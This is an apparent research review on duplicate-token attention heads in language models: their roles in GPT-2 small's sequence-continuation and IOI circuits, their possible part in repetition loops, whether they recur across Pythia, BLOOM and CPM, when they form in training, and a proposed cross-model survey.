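In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Michael Lan, Philip Torr and Fazl Barez tested GPT-2 small on texts in which a sequence is spread among other words. One text says three people were born in February, March and April, then ends with "Madison was born in", which the model should complete with "May". They compared months with numerals and number words, using 1,536 texts for each. They replaced components one at a time with an average over texts in which the sequence was random, such as "8 1 4" instead of "1 2 3", and kept only the components the model needed.

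Head 0.1 was one of the most important heads in all three circuits. Removing it lowered performance by 44% for numerals, 79% for number words and 52% for months. No other head mattered more, except head 4.4 for months.

Head 0.1's importance is odd because it is a duplicate-token head, and the members of an increasing sequence never repeat. Heads 1.5 and 4.4 are easier to explain, because head 1.5 attends between related items of the same type and head 4.4 does so only when they are in order. Head 0.1 had no visible effect on sequence members in particular. The researchers knew it as a duplicate-token head from IOI, and their texts repeat words such as "born in", so they concluded, without testing it directly, that it was probably responding to repetition in general.

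The conclusion about its attention is plausible, since Wang and colleagues had already found that head 0.1 attends to copies of random tokens. But that attention may not be why removing the head does so much damage. The random-sequence texts keep the filler words, so an average over them may preserve much of the information about which words repeat. The average certainly blurs which month or number is at each position. When there is no earlier copy, head 0.1 attends mostly to the current token and writes that token's identity. The head may therefore matter in this task because it strengthens the representation of tokens such as "March", not because it detects duplicates.

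Testing with filler words that don't repeat would help separate the two explanations. The researchers found that GPT-2 small can sometimes continue a sequence placed among random words. If removing head 0.1 did just as much damage in those texts, repetition could not explain the damage.

The study also shows that a circuit can contain a head used in another task and still fail at that task. The IOI circuit from GPT-2 small contains head 0.1 and every MLP, but when the researchers ran the sequence tasks on that circuit alone, it gave the last member of the sequence a higher logit than the next one. Its scores were between −7% and −16% of the full model's logit difference.

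### Do these heads make models repeat themselves?

Language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same words. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models became less prone to this, but that severe looping has returned in models that write long chains of reasoning. Once a loop has started, every token has an earlier copy that duplicate-token heads can attend to. It is unclear whether these heads help cause or sustain loops, because research on repetition has concentrated on induction heads.

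*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) divides explanations of looping into those based on repetitive training data and those based on the trained network. For the network, it points to copying circuits and cites work on induction heads. The mechanisms described in the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) also mainly involve induction heads. In one theory, their effect on the logits becomes so strong that it overwhelms the effect of the other heads. According to the survey, some MLP neurons then amplify the copying signal.

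Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026), in *France or Spain or Germany or France*, found that language models avoid repeating "France" at the end of a plain list of countries like the one in the title. The models generally do repeat it if the context has given the two mentions different roles, such as a place to study physics and a place to study maths. Boguraev and colleagues attribute this difference to context stored at each mention and to induction heads that attend selectively to that context. The plain list resembles IOI because the model has to avoid a name it has already seen, so duplicate-token and S-inhibition heads would be natural candidates to test there.

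#### A measurement of every head

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, measured all the attention heads of Pythia 1.4B but didn't classify any as duplicate-token or induction heads. They gave the model the beginnings of 16,000 sentences and always took its most probable next token. The text ended in a loop in 82% of cases. For each loop, they also made a prompt containing the looped passage twice, so that the model would produce the same loop by copying.

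They then estimated how strongly each head favoured the next token of the loop over the most likely alternative. Heads 4.4 and 9.9 favoured the loop in both settings, 8.12 mainly after natural text, and 10.2 mainly after the copying prompts. In natural text, many other heads also contributed a little. The same loop can therefore rely on different heads depending on how it began.

This measure isn't well suited to finding duplicate-token heads. It depends on how well a trained linear map can predict the next token from a head's output, while the main known use of a duplicate-token head's output is to inform later heads. Such a head could score low even if the loop depended on it, or score high for information that the model uses in some other way. Running the standard duplicate and induction tests on the four heads would at least show what kind they are.

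Attention plots from other studies don't establish whether duplicate-token heads are involved in loops. *LoopGuard* (2026) shows heads whose attention forms vertical stripes during a loop, meaning they keep attending to the same few positions. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads would both normally produce diagonal stripes, because the position they attend to moves forward with the current token. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) finds that attention concentrates on the start of the text and the most recent tokens, and that the recent tokens get more of it as the loop continues. Many kinds of head could produce that pattern.

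#### Possible effects in both directions

A duplicate-token signal could grow as a repetition loop continues. A head that attends equally to the current token and all its earlier copies puts half its attention on earlier copies at the first repeat, and nine tenths when there are nine earlier copies. Mahaut and Franzon found that the probability of the looped tokens also rises with each cycle, but many other signals would grow in the same way.

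The effect of a stronger signal would depend on which heads read it. It would help sustain the loop if induction heads used it to find the next token, but it might help the model escape if S-inhibition heads used it. *Talking Heads* reports that, on web text, these heads are most active in lists and other places where a repeat would be wrong. But all the tokens in a loop repeat, so a signal to avoid repeated tokens may not favour any particular way out.

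One could test this in GPT-2 small by knocking out the duplicate-token heads and the induction heads separately and counting how often the model loops. Results for the first-layer heads would be harder to interpret, because removing head 0.1 impairs even the continuation of a simple sequence, and that damage might change how often the model loops for unrelated reasons. Deleting only components 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 would be a narrower test of whether the repetition signal matters.

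## Do duplicate-token heads appear in every model, whatever its size?

Most language models probably have duplicate-token heads, but no one seems to have checked systematically. Researchers have found them in models from four families, with up to 2.8 billion parameters. There is less evidence that the heads do the same job in each of these models, and Pythia-160M may solve the IOI task without them.

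To say that every model has duplicate-token heads could mean any of four things:

- Every model has some head that attends from a repeated token to an earlier copy.
- The head sits at a similar relative depth in every model.
- It writes the same information to the residual stream.
- Later heads use that information in the same way.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, makes similar distinctions for heads in general. Heads in two models can correspond in function, position, when they form during training, how they interact with other heads, and how their weights are arranged. Trott considers only function strictly necessary for calling two heads the same, and notes that an attention pattern alone does not establish a head's function.

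### Which models have the attention pattern?

Much of the evidence outside GPT-2 comes from studies of the IOI task. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) traced the circuit in BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, and in a distilled version of CPM, a Chinese model with the same architecture and size as GPT-2 small. They used 15 sentence templates, translated with ChatGPT and checked by native speakers. BLOOM gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in all the English sentences and 95% of the Chinese ones, and CPM did so in 84.5% of the Chinese ones. After path patching, they tested the heads' attention on random tokens and identified duplicate-token heads in both models.

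The test on CPM may be weaker than the one on BLOOM. Zhang and colleagues describe the CPM test inputs as random strings of the form ABAB. If A and B are single tokens, a head that always attended two positions back would pass without comparing tokens.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia, a family of models that share their training data and have many public checkpoints. They measured performance in models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but analysed how models do the IOI task only in those with 160 million to 2.8 billion. The smallest model doesn't learn the task, and the two largest would have taken too much compute to analyse. The other models all end up about as good at IOI as the two largest, so performance alone can't show whether the largest ones use the same mechanism.

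To find duplicate-token heads, Tigges and colleagues patched paths into the S-inhibition heads and looked for heads with above-average duplicate scores on repeated random tokens. A head can score above average while putting little attention on the earlier copy of a token. Suppose 10 of a model's 1,024 heads score 0.5 and the rest score 0.007, about what they would get by spreading their attention evenly over the text. The average is then 0.012, so a head that puts 2% of its attention on the earlier copy would exceed it. The researchers also inspected the attention patterns by hand, which should have removed such heads, but they don't publish the individual duplicate scores.

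The table summarises the results for IOI. In all of these models except Pythia-160M, duplicate-token heads feed the S-inhibition heads, as in GPT-2 small.

| Model | How it encodes position | Heads attend to earlier copies | Role in the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned embeddings | Yes | Feed S-inhibition heads |
| GPT-2 Medium | Learned embeddings | Yes | Feed S-inhibition heads |
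| CPM-distilled | Learned embeddings | Yes | Also feed a copy-suppression head |
| BLOOM-560M | Penalty for distance | Yes | Feed S-inhibition heads |
| Pythia-160M | Partly rotary | Yes | Apparently none |
| Larger Pythia models, up to 2.8B | Partly rotary | Yes | Feed S-inhibition heads |

The evidence for same-token attention in Pythia-160M comes from four heads that Balogh identified, though Xu found none among the model's highest-ranked heads. Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model, also has a head with same-token attention, at least for line breaks.

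There seem to be no published duplicate scores for Llama, Gemma or Qwen models, but this doesn't suggest that the heads are missing there. Many researchers run these models on repeated random tokens to find induction heads, and they could compute a duplicate score from the same run by averaging the attention one position further back.

#### One model, two languages

Zhang and colleagues found that BLOOM uses mostly the same heads for IOI in English and Chinese. They counted how often each head contributed substantially to the residual stream across 50 sentences in each language. The counts for the two languages correlated at 0.72, compared with 0.48 between English IOI and an English task about past-tense verbs.

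These figures cover all of BLOOM's heads, so they don't measure how well the duplicate-token heads carry over between languages. But a head that matches each token with itself across nearly the whole vocabulary should also work for Chinese names, so one would expect BLOOM to use the same duplicate-token heads in both languages. CPM is a stronger test of whether the heads depend on English, because it learned from different data and still developed them.

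### Do they sit at a similar depth?

The known duplicate-token heads of GPT-2 small are in the first and fourth of its 12 layers. Head 3.0, in the fourth layer, has three layers before it, a quarter of the total. Head 6.4 of GPT-2 Medium is at the same relative depth, with six of 24 layers before it. This match is suggestive, but it rests on one head from each of two closely related models, and GPT-2 small's first-layer duplicate-token heads don't fit it.

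Researchers also find these heads in early layers partly because of how they search. In IOI studies, they look for heads that feed the S-inhibition heads, which can only receive information from earlier layers. CPM has an S-inhibition head at 7.0, for example, so any duplicate-token head that feeds it must be in layers 0 to 6. Researchers would miss a duplicate-token head in layer 10 this way, even if it mattered for another task.

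In rotary models, a first-layer duplicate-token head may add no information about the repeat, so the useful heads may have to come later than in GPT-2 small. Comparing the depths of duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 and Pythia models of similar size would test this, but Tigges and colleagues don't list the Pythia heads by layer.

For most models, only the layers of heads can be usefully compared, because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. As Trott points out, nothing in the standard architecture makes head 1 of a layer more suited to a job than head 2. Swapping all the weights of two heads in the same layer doesn't change the function the model computes. A GPT-2 small trained from a different random start could have a head just like 0.1 at 0.7 instead.

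### Do they write the same information?

No one seems to have measured directly what duplicate-token heads write in models other than GPT-2. The closest evidence comes from the S-inhibition heads in Pythia. When Tigges and colleagues removed the position information from these heads' output but kept the name information, the logit difference fell and the name-movers attended more to the repeated name. The larger Pythia models therefore seem to use a position signal, as GPT-2 small does. But that signal could come from induction heads rather than duplicate-token heads, since both feed the S-inhibition heads.

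Being part of an IOI circuit doesn't settle what a duplicate-token head writes either. In the sentences that Tigges and colleagues used for comparison, "Mary gave a drink to" replaces "John gave a drink to". The name at the second mention changes, but one of the two names still occurs twice. This has opposite consequences for two possible kinds of head:

- Path patching would miss a head that writes the same repetition flag for every name, as in the colour task.
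- A first-layer head that merely strengthens the current token would write "John" in one sentence and "Mary" in the other. Swapping its output could change the answer, and the search would find it.

So a head in a rotary model could attend to earlier copies and measurably affect the answer, yet contribute no information about repetition. Wang and colleagues ruled out this possibility for GPT-2 small's duplicate-token and induction heads as a group by changing the name and the position separately. Running the same test on only the duplicate-token heads in Pythia and BLOOM would show what those heads contribute.

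### Do later heads use the signal in the same way?

In GPT-2 small, S-inhibition heads pass the signal from the duplicate-token heads to the name-mover heads, which then avoid the repeated name. Zhang and colleagues found the same sequence in BLOOM and mostly the same one in CPM. The exception in CPM was head 11.2, a copy-suppression head that reads directly from the duplicate-token heads, not through an S-inhibition head, and lowers the logit of the repeated name.

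Copy-suppression heads also affect IOI differently in Pythia than in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 small, they make the model slightly worse at the task because they attend to the right name and lower its logit. According to Tigges and colleagues, they help in Pythia because both names already have high logits when the heads act, and the heads lower the logit of the more frequent name more.

Copy suppression gives a model a way to avoid the repeated name without a duplicate-token head. Suppose that a copy-suppression head attends equally to every mention of a name that the model is about to predict. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it puts two thirds of its attention on the two mentions of "John" and one third on "Mary". If it lowers each name's logit in proportion, "John" loses twice as much as "Mary" because it appears twice, even though nothing in the model has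 compared the two mentions.

That could partly explain why Pythia-160M seems to manage without duplicate-token heads. Its circuit includes copy-suppression heads and S-inhibition heads that can get their information from induction heads. Alternatively, the four heads that Balogh found might write only a flag, which the patching experiment could not detect. It is also not quite certain that Pythia-160M is an exception. Tigges and colleagues say that duplicate-token heads play no part in its circuit, but in describing a diagram of the same circuit, they say its S-inhibition heads rely on both induction and duplicate-token heads.

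Their numerical results can't resolve this because they count duplicate-token heads and induction heads together. They added up the absolute effects of both kinds on the S-inhibition heads and divided by the total for all heads. The result was generally above 50%, in Pythia-160M as well as in the larger models, but induction heads alone could produce a figure that high. Also, because the effects are absolute values, a head that makes the model worse at the task counts as much as one that helps.

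### When do they form in training?

Tigges and colleagues followed the Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training, with 154 checkpoints for each model. Induction heads emerged in most models soon after 2 billion tokens, and name-mover heads between 2 and 8 billion. The study also has curves for copy-suppression heads and for successor heads, which promote the next item in a sequence. It defines a score for duplicate-token heads but has no curve for them, so it can't show whether they form before or after induction heads.

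Duplicate-token heads could form before or after induction heads during training. They might form first because they need only one layer, whereas an induction head usually can't form until a previous-token head has. But an induction head improves predictions directly as soon as it works, while a duplicate-token head may be of little use until a later head reads its output. If the second factor matters more, duplicate-token heads could form late, or form early for a different purpose and take on their role in IOI afterwards.

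#### Changes after the circuit has formed

A circuit can persist while the heads in it change. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Successor head 5.9 lost its function towards the end of training, just as 11.0 was gaining it. Despite such changes, known kinds of head accounted for a roughly constant share of the model's IOI performance.

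Duplicate-token heads could replace one another in the same way, but the study doesn't track any of them individually. A duplicate-token head in a fully trained model may therefore not have had that role for most of training. The set of heads in a circuit was generally more stable in larger models, so this is more of a concern for Pythia-160M than for Pythia-2.8B.

#### Different random seeds

Trott's experiment is the best guide to what might vary between training runs, though it measures only previous-token heads. Trott tested nine random seeds for each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, at 16 checkpoints, and averaged each head's attention to the preceding token on sentences from ten English stories.

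The heads appeared at consistent times, but their layers varied more. Strong previous-token attention emerged around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. The training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. In the 14-million-parameter models, the strongest heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and there was little agreement between sizes.

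If duplicate-token heads behave similarly, the positions of heads 0.1, 0.5 and 3.0 in GPT-2 small are partly accidental. There seem to be no published results for duplicate-token heads across random seeds, and nearly all the detailed measurements come from a single trained copy of GPT-2 small. In that copy, attention fades with distance in one head and stays nearly even in another, but other copies may not divide the work this way.

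### Why induction heads have a stronger record

Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in models with up to 13 billion parameters, and outside researchers found them in GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo. Another replication, by Adam Scherlis at Redwood Research, tested idealised attention patterns in two-layer models without MLPs. Replacing the previous-token head's attention with a pattern that always attends one token back preserved 99% of the head's benefit to the model's predictions. For the induction head, a pattern that attends to exact [A][B] ... [A] matches, and otherwise to the first token, preserved about 65%. Allowing for longer matches added another 10 percentage points.

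No comparable figure seems to exist for a duplicate-token head. The equivalent experiment would make head 3.0 attend only to the most recent earlier copy of the current token, or to the first token if there was no earlier copy, and measure how much of the head's benefit remained.

More recent work studies induction heads in larger models and examines what makes them form. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) patches heads in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B to see which cause copying. It finds few, if any, heads that matter both for copying random tokens and for copying the later tokens of a multi-token concept, so the term "induction head" covers at least two roles in these models.

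Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, derived a formula for when the heads appear:

$$N \approx e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}.$$

$N$ is the number of training tokens before the heads emerge, $B$ is the number of sequences per training batch, and $C$ is the sequence length in tokens. The formula leaves out model size because it made no significant difference. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained with three seeds for each of six combinations of batch size and sequence length, and the results varied little.

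With Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens. That is earlier than the 2 billion Tigges and colleagues report, perhaps because Aoyama and colleagues count from the point where the induction score starts to rise.

The formula has no obvious counterpart for duplicate-token heads, because the two kinds of head depend on different patterns in the training text. Induction is useful when a pair of tokens repeats. In experiments by Aoyama and colleagues, induction heads didn't form with sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, which seldom contain a repeated pair. A duplicate-token head needs only a single token to repeat, which happens far more often, so it might form in models where induction heads don't.

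Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated which training samples contributed most to a head's development in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, then retrained the models with those samples removed or repeated. Removing at most 10% of the samples delayed or weakened the formation of induction and previous-token heads, and repeating them sped it up. Removing or repeating random samples had little effect. The most influential samples for induction heads were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and strings like "AczgAczgAczg".

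That kind of text repeats single tokens as well as pairs, so it might also help duplicate-token heads form. But Chen and colleagues didn't test those heads, and the samples that mattered for induction heads were largely different from those that mattered for other heads. Their method starts from a score for the head of interest, so a researcher could answer the question by using the duplicate score instead of the induction score.

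This work on induction heads doesn't imply that the same models have duplicate-token heads. The usual induction circuit contains a previous-token head but no duplicate-token head, so a model could have excellent induction heads and no duplicate-token heads.

### Why models are hard to compare

GPT-2 and Pythia differ in position encoding, training data and tokenizer, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of position encoding. BLOOM uses a third method, which lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the tokens. Each head has its own fixed penalty rate, so its duplicate score falls with distance much as head 0.1's does. BLOOM-560M has 16 heads per layer, with rates from about 0.7 down to 0.004. With copies 100 tokens back, a first-layer head that matches the current token and the copy equally well can have a duplicate score of 0.40 at the lowest rate, but only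 about 0.002 at a rate of 0.06. Head numbers are usually arbitrary, but in BLOOM they determine how far back a head can attend. A low duplicate score in BLOOM may therefore be due more to the penalty than to a poor match.

A model with more heads is more likely to have one that passes a test by accident. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and Pythia-2.8B has 1,024. If every head had an independent 1% chance of passing by accident, the chance of at least one pass would be 76% in GPT-2 small and over 99.99% in Pythia-2.8B. So finding "at least one" duplicate-token head in every large model would mean little without a strict threshold. The same problem affects Trott's finding that the larger models had a higher peak of previous-token attention, because the peak is the score of the best head and a larger model has more heads to choose from.

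Larger Pythia models tended to have larger IOI circuits, with more heads sharing the same role. Knocking out one duplicate-token head in a large model could therefore have little effect, even if the group as a whole was essential.

Differences between tokenizers complicate comparisons across models. Zhang and colleagues used only names that are a single token in each model they tested. If a name is split into three tokens, as "Dursley" is, a duplicate-token head can match each token separately, and the S-inhibition heads would have to collect information from several positions. Vocabulary sizes vary widely, so some names that are single tokens in one model may be split in another. Random tokens avoid this problem, but larger vocabularies contain more rare tokens, which the model may have learned poorly.

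### A survey that would settle it

Trott's set of models would be a good place to start. It contains 36 trained models with 16 checkpoints each, or 576 versions to test, and Trott ran the whole analysis on a laptop. Trott's sentences would have to be replaced, since a single sentence seldom repeats many tokens. Repeated and shuffled random tokens would work, along with names that are single tokens in every model. The early checkpoints matter most for finding when the heads form. Pythia has checkpoints at 256 and 512 steps, or about 0.5 and 1 billion tokens, whereas the first OLMo checkpoint comes after 4 billion.

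For each head, the survey should record the attention to the earlier copy, the token after it, the current token and an unrelated position at a similar distance. Attention to the unrelated position would show how many heads pass the threshold by chance. Reporting the share of heads that pass, as well as the number, would make small and large models comparable. The survey could then extend to larger Pythia models and the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, using the same texts and threshold.

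Attention scores would show only the heads' attention patterns and depth. To find out what the heads write, a researcher could record each head's output at the second mention of a name, then change one thing at a time: remove the repeat, move the first mention, or use a different name throughout. A general repetition flag should change only when the repeat is removed, while a position signal should change when the first mention moves. Patching all of a model's duplicate-token heads together, but separately from its induction heads, would then measure how much the S-inhibition heads depend on the duplicate-token heads.

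Measuring the effect of position encoding requires new training runs, because no existing pair of model families differs only in position encoding. To isolate the effect, one could train three versions of the same small model on the same data, one with learned position embeddings, one with rotary encoding and one with a distance penalty, using several seeds for each.
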